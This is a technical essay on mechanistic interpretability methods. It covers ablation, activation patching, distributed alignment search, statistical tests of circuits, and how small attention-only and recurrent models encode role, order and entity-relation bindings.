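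Suppose that removing either first-layer head leaves accuracy at 100%, but removing both reduces it to 33%, the same as guessing among the three digits. Each head can compensate for the loss of the other, so removing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Real models also have backup heads. The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, which Makelov and colleagues (2025) reproduce, has eight of them, along with three heads that copy the right name. Researchers can account for backups by removing heads in groups. Testing every combination is impractical in a large model, but three heads have only eight combinations.

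### Activation patching

Removal shows that the model can use either route, but not how much weight each has when both are present. Activation patching can. It copies an activation from one run into another and checks whether the answer follows. A good second input here is "red 4 green 7 blue 2 blue", which swaps the two colours and has the answer 2. The patches go into the run on the original input:

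| Output copied from the second run | Answer by the label route | Answer by the position route |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, at positions 4 and 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Duplicate-token head, at position 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Lookup head, at position 7 | 2 | 2 |

Patching the lookup head doesn't show which route the model uses, because both routes pass through it. The other two patches leave all the heads in place but make the two routes give different answers. If the first patch changes the answer to 2 and the second leaves it at 7, the labels influence the answer more than the positions do.

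Patching cannot reveal how a model uses information that both inputs share. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives a code-completion example in which both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copied the name. Here, both inputs have the same digits in the same places, so showing that the lookup head copies them would require another pair with different digits.

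Patching can also put a model in a state that never occurs naturally, such as one where labels and positions don't match. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Grant and colleagues found that several kinds of intervention often produce such unnatural states, and analysed when they are harmless.

### Can patching part of a vector create the effect it seems to find?

Researchers often want to patch just the part of a vector that stores one variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds this part by training a direction until patching along it changes the output in the intended way.

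Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work for the wrong reason. In their three-unit network with input 1, patching in values from a run with input 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden vector from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input were 5. Yet $h_1$ never affects the output, and $h_2$ is always zero in normal runs. The patch turns the difference in $h_1$ between the two runs into a change in $h_2$, which activates a dormant pathway to the output.

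They found what they took to be the same illusion in GPT-2 small. In the name-completion task, patching one MLP layer's whole hidden activation strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching a single direction that DAS found in that layer reduced the preference by 46.7%. When they kept only the part of this direction that affects the MLP's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after.

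In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" and described these effects as facts about the geometry of representations. They argued that the check would also reject $h_3$, even though that unit carries the signal in the toy network. By their calculation, the readable part of $h_3$ moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

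This objection depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Patching along the whole line it spans, which is the check Makelov and colleagues describe, gives 5. But patching along the misleading direction also gives 5, because the output depends on only one direction, so the toy network can't show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift in preference matters even without a flip, since several components may contribute to one signal.

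In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proposed comparing the effect of patching part of a state with the effect of patching the whole state. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with MLPs, patching a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) just before the output moved the answer about three times as far as patching the whole state. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match a target effect instead of rewarding it for ever larger effects.

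The reference is useful, but it wouldn't expose every dormant pathway. In the three-unit network, patching the misleading direction changes the output by 4, patching the direction $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes it by −4, and patching $h_3$ changes it by 4. Patching the whole state also changes it by 4, so the misleading direction's effect doesn't look inflated. For the invented model, it is safer to patch a head's full output first, and then check in the weights whether the lookup head reads the proposed direction.

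### A model with only the proposed mechanism

One can also write down a tiny model that contains nothing except the proposed mechanism. For the lookup task, let a matching label add $l$ to the lookup head's attention score and a matching position add $p$, with all other scores at zero. The weight on the right digit is then

$$\frac{e^{l+p}}{e^{l+p} + 6}$$

Suppose this weight is 0.96 with the previous-token head removed and 0.985 with the duplicate-token head removed. Then $p \approx 5$ and $l \approx 6$. When patching makes the routes disagree, the reduced model predicts weights of about 0.72 on the digit with the matching label and 0.27 on the other. The transformer could easily fail to match these numbers, so a match would be good evidence for the reduced model.

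A reduced model can reproduce the behaviour it was built to reproduce, so researchers should also test whether it predicts something new. Guo and colleagues built a three-parameter reduced model for a chaining task and compared its training curve with the full transformer's.

### The dispute over testing circuits

The heads and connections that carry out a task form a circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers should test proposed circuits statistically. They set three strict tests:

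- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other about half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a useless one, which they estimated by adding random paths to the circuit.

Two circuits that programmers had compiled into a model's weights passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality. A circuit for completing Python documentation, from a four-layer attention-only model, passed only minimality. GPT-2 small's circuits for completing names and comparing years passed none. Shi and colleagues could delete about half the connections in the year circuit without making it less faithful. But both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random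 circuits with 90% of the model's connections.

The strict tests can mislead. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit or the full model scores higher, but ignores by how much. In the invented model, a circuit with only the label route would answer every question correctly but fail this test, because it would score slightly below the full model each time. The same circuit would pass the independence test, because removing it also cuts the lookup head's link to the output, so the test would not reveal the position route. A circuit also passes when there are too few data to reject it, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

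Later work mostly adds to these tests. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes in data or settings can produce very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that circuits remain stable when the dataset changes. When a search tries many candidates, a good score may be luck, so *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds error bounds that remain valid as the search continues.

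*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers an algorithm that provably finds a faithful circuit from which no single component can be removed. But more than one circuit can meet that standard. If the required accuracy is 100%, the label route and the position route both qualify. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that a significant result on its own test establishes neither minimality nor uniqueness. For small models with backups, the lack of uniqueness seems more serious than the lack of minimality.

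### What makes a claim strong

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. For the lookup model, the claim would be that it relies mainly on labels and uses positions as a backup. The weights should contain a matching mechanism for each route. Removing both first-layer heads should destroy the ability, but removing only one should not, and the conflicting patches should give values close to the predicted 0.72 and 0.27. All of this should hold for colour–digit pairs not used in the analysis.

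That would be strong evidence about one trained model. To show how such models usually solve the task, researchers also need to train several from different random starting weights, because another run might learn only one of the routes.

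## How can a weighted sum of tokens settle role and order?

An attention head adds up copies of the tokens it reads, scaled by its attention weights. In two small attention-only models, researchers found relations that depend on these weights rather than on a separate direction for each role. One model adds two names and subtracts one of them to find the name that appears only once. The other combines two tokens in a single vector and records their order by giving them unequal weights.

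### Picking the name that appears once

Each of Adhikari's inputs consists of a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a second marker. At the second marker, the model has to predict the name that appears only once. After "John Mary John" the answer is Mary, and after "John Mary Mary" it is John. Six names give 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be the repeated one, which makes 60 inputs.

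At the second marker, a model without an attention layer has no access to the names in the input, so it gives each of the six possible names a probability of about 1/6. A model with one head narrows the choice to the two names in the input and gives each a probability of about half. Adhikari argues that one head can't choose between them because it can't both detect the right name and copy it.

The single head cannot solve the task by treating all names alike and raising each name's logit in proportion to the attention that name receives. If its attention weights on the three name positions are $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, it needs $a_1 > a_2 + a_3$ to answer "John Mary Mary" correctly and $a_2 > a_1 + a_3$ to answer "John Mary John". Adding the two inequalities gives $0 > 2a_3$, which is impossible because attention weights cannot be negative. If the head instead lowers the logits of the names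 it attends to, the four absent names end up with the highest logits.

The right name appears once in the input, while every wrong name appears either twice or not at all. A head that only adds up copies can favour names with many copies or names with few, but not names with exactly one. The best it can do is ignore the third name and split its attention between the first two, which gives each a probability of about half.

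The two-head model gets round this because one head adds the two names and the other subtracts the wrong one. Here is a simplified version for "John Mary John", with made-up logits:

| | Mary | John | Each absent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive head | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Contrastive head | 6 | −6 | 6 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The softmax turns the bottom row into a probability of about 99% for Mary. The additive head alone would exclude the absent names but leave Mary and John tied at about 50%. The contrastive head alone would exclude John, the repeated name, but leave Mary tied with the four absent names at 20%, because lowering John's score raises every other name relative to him.

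Adhikari's own measurements compare only the right and wrong names. For those two names, the contrastive row is exactly "Mary minus John", although it also favours people who aren't in the input.

### How does the contrastive head find the wrong name?

Adhikari reports that the contrastive head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two appears only once. A head that did this would have found the answer before copying anything, but the architecture doesn't allow it on individual inputs.

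The query comes from the second marker, which is the same in every input, and each key contains only one name and its position. The ratio between the attention that a given first and second name receive is therefore fixed, whichever of them is repeated. The third name changes only the total by which the softmax divides.

Averaging over inputs can still produce the pattern that Adhikari saw. Suppose a head gives every John four times the weight of every Mary, regardless of position:

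| Input | First name | Second name | Third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary Mary | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Mary John John | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average when the first name appears once | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| John Mary John | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Mary John Mary | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Average when the second name appears once | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

This head attends most to the right answer on average, although it only attends more to John than to other names. Adhikari's heatmaps average over many names, so they can't show that the head picks out the unrepeated name.

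Another of Adhikari's experiments suggests a simpler mechanism. When every name had the same averaged embedding, so that only positions could guide attention, the additive head still attended to the first two names. The contrastive head attended mostly to the third name, which is always the wrong answer. A head that attends to the third name and lowers its score is enough for the arithmetic above.

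The eigenvalues of the OV circuits broadly fit this difference between the heads. The additive head amplifies the names it reads. Half of the contrastive head's eigenvalues are real and positive, and the other half are complex with negative real parts. Adhikari interprets this as copying in some dimensions and a combination of rotation and inversion in others.

The QK eigenvalues are harder to use. The additive head has a real eigenvalue of about −5.2 and a complex pair of about 2.3 ± 1.6i. These nearly cancel, so its summary score is −0.06. The contrastive head has a negative eigenvalue of about −17.5 and a score of −0.65, which Adhikari interprets as a sign of strong suppression. But the QK table covers every pair of tokens, and only the row for the second marker affects the answer in a one-layer model. The table also leaves out positions, which both heads rely on.

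Adhikari also trained the two-head model without position embeddings. Its accuracy was about 70%, and it gave the right name an average probability of about 67%. The two heads now had similar attention patterns, with most attention on the right name. Averaging produces the same result in the table above.

Without positions, neither head can single out the third name for subtraction. If the model also treated all names alike, both heads would receive the same counts of zero, one and two, and adding them together would leave the same difficulty as using a single head. To reach 70%, the model must be treating some names differently from others. Adhikari describes this as falling back on "purely semantic contextual relationships", but with six arbitrary symbols it could equally be an ad hoc set of biases that happens to give the right answer on 42 of the 60 inputs.

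### What changes with a second layer?

Adhikari then trained a model with two layers of one head each, in which a head can find the name that appears once. In the first layer, the query at the third position comes from the third name, so the head can attend to the earlier name that differs from it. The attention maps show this preference, and the second-layer head then reads mostly from the third position.

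To find out how the layers work together, Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from one input of the second-layer head at a time:

| Input without the first layer's output | Drop in accuracy | Inputs still right, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Query (Q-composition) | about 100% | 0 |
| Values (V-composition) | about 93% | 4 |
| Keys (K-composition) | about 27% | 44 |

The paper's abstract says that the model composes mainly through queries and keys, but these numbers suggest queries and values. The large V-composition effect makes sense if the first layer has already moved the answer to the third position. The Q-composition result needs careful interpretation. Guessing between the two names would still get about half the inputs right, so an accuracy near zero means that the subtraction pushed the model towards wrong answers and didn't just remove information.

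Adhikari suggests that composition may be easier to learn than two separate subspaces in one layer. The comparison isn't quite even, since each head has eight dimensions in the two-layer model but only four in the one-layer model.

GPT-2 small, which has MLPs, also relies on composition for this task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) traced its circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* and found that early heads detect the repeated name. Later heads move this information to the end of the sentence and change the queries there, so the heads that copy names attend less to the repeated name and more to the other.

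GPT-2 small and the one-layer model therefore both suppress the repeated name. GPT-2 small mainly does this by suppressing attention to the name before the copying, while the one-layer model subtracts from the name's logit. The two-layer model, with its heavy use of Q-composition, looks more like GPT-2 small in this respect.

Adhikari attributes the longer circuit to multi-task training, but the fixed template seems at least as important. The wrong name is always third in the toy task, so a head can find it by position, but in ordinary sentences it could be almost anywhere. Adhikari didn't test other lengths or sentence structures. Every training batch also contained all 60 inputs, so there were no unseen pairs to test whether the two-head circuit implements a general rule.

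### Copying an ordered pair

In Adhikari's one-layer model, the amounts have different signs. *Order by Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports a code in which the amounts differ only in size. A later abstract, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, describes its task as ordered bigram copying, in which the model sees two tokens and has to output them in the same order. The aim is to understand what happens when a transformer compresses a sequence into a fixed-size vector, as transformers trained on graph problems can do.

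The model has no separate feature for order and relies on the two tokens' relative weights instead. To see how this works, let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular vectors of length one, and let the first token get 70% of the weight:

$$r_{ab} = 0.7a + 0.3b, \qquad r_{ba} = 0.3a + 0.7b$$

A head can produce weights of 0.7 and 0.3 by scoring the first position about 0.85 higher than the second, since $e^{0.85} \approx 0.7/0.3$. The vectors for the two orders then differ by $0.4(a - b)$, or by $(\alpha - \beta)(a - b)$ for general weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If both weights are 0.5, the difference is zero and no later layer can recover the order.

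Adding $0.4(b - a)$ to $r_{ab}$ gives exactly $r_{ba}$, so changing the amounts of $a$ and $b$, without introducing a new direction, should make the model output the tokens in reverse. Some evidence supports this. When researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the copying model and scaled one of its latents, the model swapped 49.8% of its outputs. Scaling a latent that only marked whether a token was present shouldn't have that effect.

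### Reading out the second item

The first item is easy to read because it has the largest weight, but the second stands out only after the first is removed.

One solution is to feed the first output back in. Language models normally do this, since each token they produce becomes part of the input for the next. Once the model has output $a$, it can subtract some amount $c$ of $a$ from the stored sum:

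$$r_{ab} - ca = (0.7 - c)a + 0.3b$$

The largest weight now belongs to $b$ if $c$ is more than 0.4. For example, $c = 0.5$ leaves $0.2a + 0.3b$.

This is the same arithmetic as in Adhikari's task. After the model has output $a$, the tokens so far are $a$, $b$ and $a$, and the next one is whichever appears only once. Only the first output depends on the unequal weights, because the subtraction that gives the second would work just as well from $0.5a + 0.5b$.

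Attention offers another solution if the model can still attend to the original tokens. Suppose a later head uses the stored sum, with its sign reversed, as a query and scores $a$ at −7 and $b$ at −3. The softmax then gives $b$ about 98% of the attention. Tokens absent from the input get none because they have no position. But this would defeat the purpose of a bottleneck, which is to make the stored vector the only route from input to output.

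The best experimental evidence on the readout comes from recurrent networks. Csordás and colleagues trained probes to decode the final state of their small networks. Linear probes and small MLPs, which had to produce the whole sequence at once, failed, as did a recurrent probe that didn't receive its own outputs as input. Probes that removed each token before reading the next succeeded, and one designed for this code was 98% accurate.

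### Relative and absolute sizes

The smallest gated recurrent units (GRUs) used the onion code, in which each position has its own absolute scale. In a GRU, a gate controls how much of each new input enters each channel of the state. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. In a network with 1,024 channels, the gates for different channels closed sharply at different times, which gave each position its own part of the state.

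To edit a token at position $j$, Csordás and colleagues learned a scale for each channel:

$$s_j = g\gamma^j + \beta j + b$$

In this formula, $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned numbers, so $b$ isn't a token. The exponential term accounts for most of the effect. The edits succeeded 87% of the time in the 64-channel network, but only 21% with $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both fixed at 1.

Doubling a stored vector keeps the relative sizes of its parts but changes their absolute sizes, which can break the readout. Suppose an onion code with scales of 1 and 0.1 stores $a$ then $b$ as $a + 0.1b$. The readout finds $a$, subtracts one unit of it, and finds $b$ in the remaining $0.1b$. Doubling the vector gives $2a + 0.2b$. Subtracting one unit of $a$ now leaves $a + 0.2b$, so the readout returns $a$ again instead of $b$.

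If relative size encodes order, doubling $0.7a + 0.3b$ to $1.4a + 0.6b$ still leaves $a$ first, because it has the larger share. However, the doubling can cause an error at the second step. Subtracting $0.5a$ now leaves $0.9a + 0.6b$, so $a$ would be read out again instead of $b$. The model can avoid this by suppressing the first output very strongly, provided the same token never has to appear twice. So the order is relative, but the readout may still depend on absolute size.

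Each code suits its architecture. Gates that gradually close produce progressively smaller scales. A softmax divides a fixed total among positions, so a single head can easily give one token a larger share than another.

### Repeated items and longer lists

Repeated items aren't a problem for a pair. The pair $(a, a)$ becomes $0.7a + 0.3a = a$, and subtracting $0.5a$ leaves $0.5a$, so the model outputs $a$ again. Subtracting any amount between 0.4 and 1 works whether the two items are the same or different.

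With three items, repeats can give different sequences the same weighted sum. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $(a, b, b)$ and $(b, a, a)$ both give $0.5a + 0.5b$. Always reading the right item first requires each weight to be larger than the sum of all later ones, because the later items may all be the same. Weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 meet this condition.

The weights quickly become hard to tell apart as the list grows. If they have to add up to one, the best possible value of the smallest gap that the readout must detect is:

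| Items in the list | Without repeats | With repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 5 | 1/15 | 1/31 |
| 9 | 1/45 | 1/511 |

The first column comes from evenly spaced weights, and the second from weights that halve at each step. This may be why the onion code relies on an exponential scale. Csordás and colleagues used sequences of up to nine tokens and allowed tokens to repeat.

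A gap of 1/511 is also close to the precision limit of 16-bit numbers (bf16), which have only about eight significant bits. The recurrent networks could learn the code even in this format. Csordás and colleagues suggest that many channels store the same information, which makes up for the rounding, but they don't know how much information such a code can hold.

Access is a more basic limit. An onion code works for repeating a sequence from one end to the other, but Csordás and colleagues point out that it can't serve as general storage, because getting the fifth item means removing the first four. With a pair, only one item has to be removed, but a model that often needed the second item without the first would still be better off with a separate direction for each role.

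### Noise and normalisation

A larger gap between the two items' weights makes their order clearer, but it also makes the second item harder to distinguish from absent ones. If the weights add up to one, the best compromise is 2/3 and 1/3, because the second item's weight is then halfway between the first item's weight and zero, the weight of absent items.

Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every coordinate reverses the apparent order of a given pair about 0.2% of the time when the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. When the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, it does so about 24% of the time. Overlap between the tokens' vectors also makes reversals more likely. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the gap between the readings for $a$ and $b$ shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 if their dot product is 0.5 instead of zero.

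Dividing the whole vector by its length, as layer normalization roughly does, preserves a 7:3 ratio. It turns $0.7a + 0.3b$ into about $0.92a + 0.39b$. For an onion code, the same step would change the scales that the readout relies on, by an amount that depends on which tokens are in the sequence and whether any repeat. Relative sizes are therefore more plausible than an onion code in a standard transformer. But normalizing the sum can't correct an item whose own vector was too short before it was added.

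### Did the task force this solution?

*Order by Scale* contrasts its result with additive matrix binding. Whether both are available to a model depends on how many routes lead into the stored vector.

If a single first-layer head writes the vector, the model must use a relative-magnitude code, because only that head's attention weights can record the order. With two heads, the model could use additive matrix binding instead, so a relative-magnitude code would be much more surprising.

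*Investigating Relational Composition* describes one attention-only model in which the two first-layer heads did split the work. One stored the entity and relation of each fact, and the other stored the answer. The model's task was quite different, though. Each fact had its own position, and the model was 256 numbers wide, so there was little need to compress the information.

The recurrent networks show more directly how a network's set-up can determine which code it uses. One factor is how much space each code needs. With 30 symbols and nine positions, a separate direction for each combination would take 270 directions, whereas an onion code needs only 30. Networks of intermediate size tended to store pairs of neighbouring tokens. Swapping the subspaces for such pairs worked 54% of the time with 128 channels and 97% with 256, but only 1% in the two smallest networks.

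Space is only part of the explanation, because how a model has to read its memory can also determine how it writes to it. When Csordás and colleagues trained small networks without feeding their outputs back in, the networks learned separate subspaces despite having no more room. Without that feedback, a network can't remove one token to reach the next, so it couldn't use an onion code.

The copying transformer could be tested in the same way, by comparing one head with two, a narrow stream with a wide one, and feedback with none. If the model still used unequal weights with two heads and a wide stream, that would suggest that training favors them. *Order by Scale* does not remove its constraints or look for the code in large language models, and leaves both to future work. Its result shows that an attention-only transformer can store order this way, but not that it would when other codes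 are available.

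## How does a two-layer model look up a fact by entity and relation?

To look up a fact, a model has to pick the right one from several and return just the answer, whereas copying an ordered pair only requires keeping two tokens in order. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* and a project member's write-up, *Investigating Relational Composition*, describe how one attention-only transformer looks up facts. Its first layer gives each fact an address (the entity and relation) and a payload (the answer). Its second layer compares the question with the addresses and copies the payload of the best match.

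### The task and the model

Each prompt has five to eight facts, each ending in a comma, followed by a question that gives the relation before the entity. With ordinary words in place of the synthetic tokens, a shortened prompt would be "Alice lives-in Paris, Alice works-in Rome, Bob lives-in London, lives-in Alice ?", and the answer is Paris.

The model has two layers with two heads each and a 256-dimensional residual stream. It trained on 16 million samples and reached 100% accuracy on validation and test data. The analysis used 8,000 held-out prompts.

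If the question were "Alice lives-in ?", an induction head that matches two tokens at once could continue the earlier pattern. The reversed order prevents this because "lives-in Alice" never occurs among the facts.

A score of 100% is also more informative than 95% would be, because with 100 entities and only a handful of facts, the entity alone usually identifies the right fact. If the facts were drawn at random, another fact would share the queried entity in only about 5% of prompts, or some 430 of the 8,000. A model that ignored the relation would get nearly all the other prompts right, so only those few hundred test whether the model uses the relation.

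### What the first layer writes

Every fact ends with the same token, a comma, so the residual stream at that position initially contains no information about the fact. The two first-layer heads add this information, with the address head collecting the entity and relation and the payload head collecting the answer. At the question mark, the address head also collects the queried relation and entity.

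The write-up supports this division of labour with linear probes:

| Variable | Position | Where the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Comma | Stream before the first layer | 1.13% |
| Answer | Comma | Address head | 0.0% |
| Answer | Comma | Payload head | 100% |
| Entity and relation together | Comma | Address head | 100% |
| Queried entity | Question mark | Address head | 100% |
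| Queried relation | Question mark | Address head | 100% |

Guessing among 100 answers would be right about 1% of the time, which explains the first row. The 0.0% in the second row is odd, because a probe with no information should also score about 1%. It may reflect a quirk of the probe or the data split. The table doesn't show whether the payload head also carries some of the address.

A linear probe can reach 100% on entity and relation together even if the model doesn't have a separate direction for each of the 1,000 pairs. The probe can add a score for the entity to a score for the relation, and the right pair gets the highest total. The 100% is therefore consistent with the model storing 1,000 unrelated vectors or just adding two parts together.

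### How much does the additive fit show?

To distinguish these possibilities, the write-up fits the sum $\mu + u_E + v_R$ to the address head's average output for each pair of entity $E$ and relation $R$. The fit explains 99.8% of the variance between pairs. The cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors averages 0.9996, with a minimum of 0.9921 (an angle of about 7 degrees). The cosines are weaker evidence than the variance explained, because a large shared $\mu$ would make all the vectors point in similar directions.

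The write-up correctly concludes that the model did not learn an arbitrary vector for each pair, but a first-layer attention head could hardly have done so, because it can only write a weighted sum of what it reads. With a weight of $\alpha$ on the entity and $\beta$ on the relation, its output is already an entity part plus a relation part. The fit can fail only if the weights, or the rest of what the head reads, change from pair to pair. So the 99.8% mainly shows that the head divides its attention in nearly the same way for every pair. It is weaker evidence about whether training prefers sums to lookup tables. The same fit would be a much stronger result in a model with an MLP between the two attention layers, because that model could build a table.

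The discovery that matters more is that one head collects both parts and that the second layer can work with their sum.

### Finding the right comma

A second-layer head forms its query at the question mark and its keys at the commas. Each comma's score is the dot product between the query and that comma's key. In both second-layer heads, the correct comma had the highest score in every test prompt. Its average lead over the highest-scoring wrong comma was 103.2 in one head and 102.5 in the other.

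These leads are large enough for softmax to strongly favor the right comma, whether or not they already include the usual division by $\sqrt{d}$. If they don't, and each head is 128 numbers wide (half the stream, as is common), a lead of 103.2 shrinks to about 9.1, which would still give the right comma about 9,000 times the weight of the runner-up. The comparison covers only commas, so it doesn't measure how much attention goes to other tokens.

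As a control, the write-up also pairs each head's queries with the other head's keys, a comparison a transformer never makes. These mixed pairings found the right comma about as often as chance, so the match depends on a head's query and key matrices having adapted to each other during training.

Both second-layer heads find the right comma, so one may be a backup for the other, or both may help write the answer. The margins don't show which is true.

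### Why is a sum enough?

Suppose that the vectors for Alice, Bob, "lives in" and "works in" all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The question is then Alice + lives-in, and each fact's address is also a sum of two parts. The dot product counts how many parts match. In this table, softmax multiplies the score by 5 before taking the exponential:

| Fact | Entity matches | Relation matches | Score | $e^{5 \times \text{score}}$ | Attention |
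|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice lives in Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 | 22,026 | 98.7% |
| Alice works in Rome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 148 | 0.7% |
| Bob lives in London | 0 | 1 | 1 | 148 | 0.7% |

The order of the entity and relation in the question makes no difference, because lives-in + Alice is the same sum as Alice + lives-in. The reversal that makes an induction head fail therefore doesn't affect this circuit.

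The exponential turns the count into something close to an "and", because it converts a sum into a product:

$$e^{5(m_E + m_R)} = e^{5m_E} \cdot e^{5m_R}$$

Here $m_E$ is 1 if the entity matches and 0 otherwise, and $m_R$ does the same for the relation. At a scale of 5, each match multiplies the weight by 148, so a fact that matches on both has 148 times the weight of a fact that matches on only one. At a scale of 1, the right fact would get only 58% of the attention. A longer list needs a larger scale. With eight facts, seven of which match on only the entity or the relation, a scale of 5 gives the right one 95.5% of the attention, and reaching 99% takes a scale of about 6.5.

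The address itself contains no such "and". Two pairs of addresses have the same total:

$$(\text{Alice} + \text{lives}) + (\text{Bob} + \text{works}) = (\text{Alice} + \text{works}) + (\text{Bob} + \text{lives})$$

Any linear readout must therefore give the two sides the same total as well. It can't return 1 for Alice-lives and 0 for the other three, because that would require 1 = 0. The scores obey this rule, with 2 + 0 on one side and 1 + 1 on the other, but the attention weights don't. The model forms the conjunction when it compares addresses with a question, and no direction in the stored vector stands for it. (A threshold of 1.5 on the score would also pick out Alice-lives, but a threshold is another nonlinear step.)

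Both matches also have to count towards the same head's score. If one second-layer head searched by entity and another by relation, the first would split its attention between Paris and Rome, and the second between Paris and London. Paris would still get twice as much total attention as either of the other cities. But if Alice worked in London instead of Rome, London would get as much as Paris, even though no single fact linked it to both "Alice" and "lives in".

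In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026), hand-built attention layers use the same principle. The score is the number of matching binary digits, and a multiplier of 9,999 makes the softmax put almost all the weight on the best match. The layers also have a null key, which supplies a default output when nothing matches.

Without such a default, the lookup doesn't strictly require both the entity and the relation to match, because softmax gives the most attention to the best match available, however poor it is. If the question in the example were "works-in Bob", which no fact answers, Rome and London would each score 1 and split nearly all the attention. A default entry with a fixed score of 1.5 would fix this, since it would score below a full match and above a partial one. Training gave the model no incentive to learn one, because every question in its task had an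 answer.

### Does a trained head match part by part?

The worked example assumes that the score splits neatly into an entity match and a relation match. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, tested something similar with a single trained attention head. They gave it 16 vectors, each the sum of a payload, two hidden variables and some noise. The head had to return the payload of the vector whose two variables matched those in a separate "selector" vector. It reached 99% accuracy in most settings.

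The hidden variables entered the selector through different matrices from those used for the 16 vectors, so the head had to learn which directions corresponded. If $z_q$ lists the variables in the selector and $z_k$ those in a candidate, the score, leaving out noise and payload, is

$$q \cdot k = z_q^\top G\, z_k$$

where $G$ shows how strongly each component on one side interacts with each component on the other. When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, $G$ was strongest along its diagonal. Each component mainly matched its own counterpart, as in the table above. When the head was too narrow, different components also interacted. Lee and colleagues suggest that softmax makes this compression workable, because a winner can stand out even when the scores are somewhat muddled.

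Swapping the parts of two keys that held both hidden variables moved all the attention from the original position to the other position, while swapping random parts of the same size moved far less attention.

This experiment supports the matching half of the mechanism but not the writing half, because the experimenters built the sums themselves. In the fact-lookup model, the first layer has to learn to build them. Its job is easier in another way, because the same address head writes both the stored addresses and the question, so they start in nearly the same format. There may also be enough room to keep the parts separate, since the 100 entities and ten relations need at most 110 directions, which would fit in a head 128 numbers wide.

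### Moving an address

Probes and dot products show that the address is available and that the second layer could use it. The write-up then tests whether the address determines the answer, by changing the address head's output at the commas. For the question "lives-in Alice", the experiment amounts to this:

| Change | Address with Paris | Address with London | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Alice + lives-in | Bob + lives-in | Paris |
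| Copy the address to a wrong fact | Alice + lives-in | Alice + lives-in | Uncertain between the two |
| Also corrupt the original | Corrupted | Alice + lives-in | London |

The uncertainty in the middle row is good evidence that the model searches by address. Two facts now match the question equally well, so softmax should split its attention and return a mixture of both payloads. If the copied vector had carried the answer, or if the model had given more attention to the most recent match, copying the vector wouldn't have produced a near tie.

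Corrupting the original address breaks the tie. On average, the logit of the wrong fact's answer minus that of the right answer rose from −24.46 before any change to +24.49 after both changes. This corresponds to a shift from odds of about 40 billion to one for the right answer to about the same odds against it. Corruption alone might also drive the model away from Paris, but it wouldn't explain why the model so strongly prefers one particular wrong fact.

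The near-perfect reversal also gives some evidence about the combination missing from the probe table. If the payload head carried a second copy of the address that the model relied on, London's comma would still contain some trace of Bob after the patch, and the match should be weaker than the original. The evidence is less direct for the final step, in which the second layer copies the payload into the output. It comes from the model outputting London's payload once London has the right address.

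These patches replace the whole address, so they don't test whether the model matches a sum. A sharper test would change only one part, for example by adding $v_{\text{works}} - v_{\text{lives}}$ to the address of "Alice lives in Paris". If the model matches a sum, it should answer the question "works-in Alice" with Paris. The write-up reports no edit of this kind. The swaps by Lee and colleagues come closest, though in a simpler model.

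### An induction head with more to carry

An induction head also labels a position in the first layer and searches for the label in the second. Looking up a fact requires more from the first layer:

| | Induction head | Fact lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The current token | Entity and relation, collected by the address head |
| Key | The preceding token | Entity and relation, collected by the address head |
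| Value | The position's own token | The answer, collected by the payload head |

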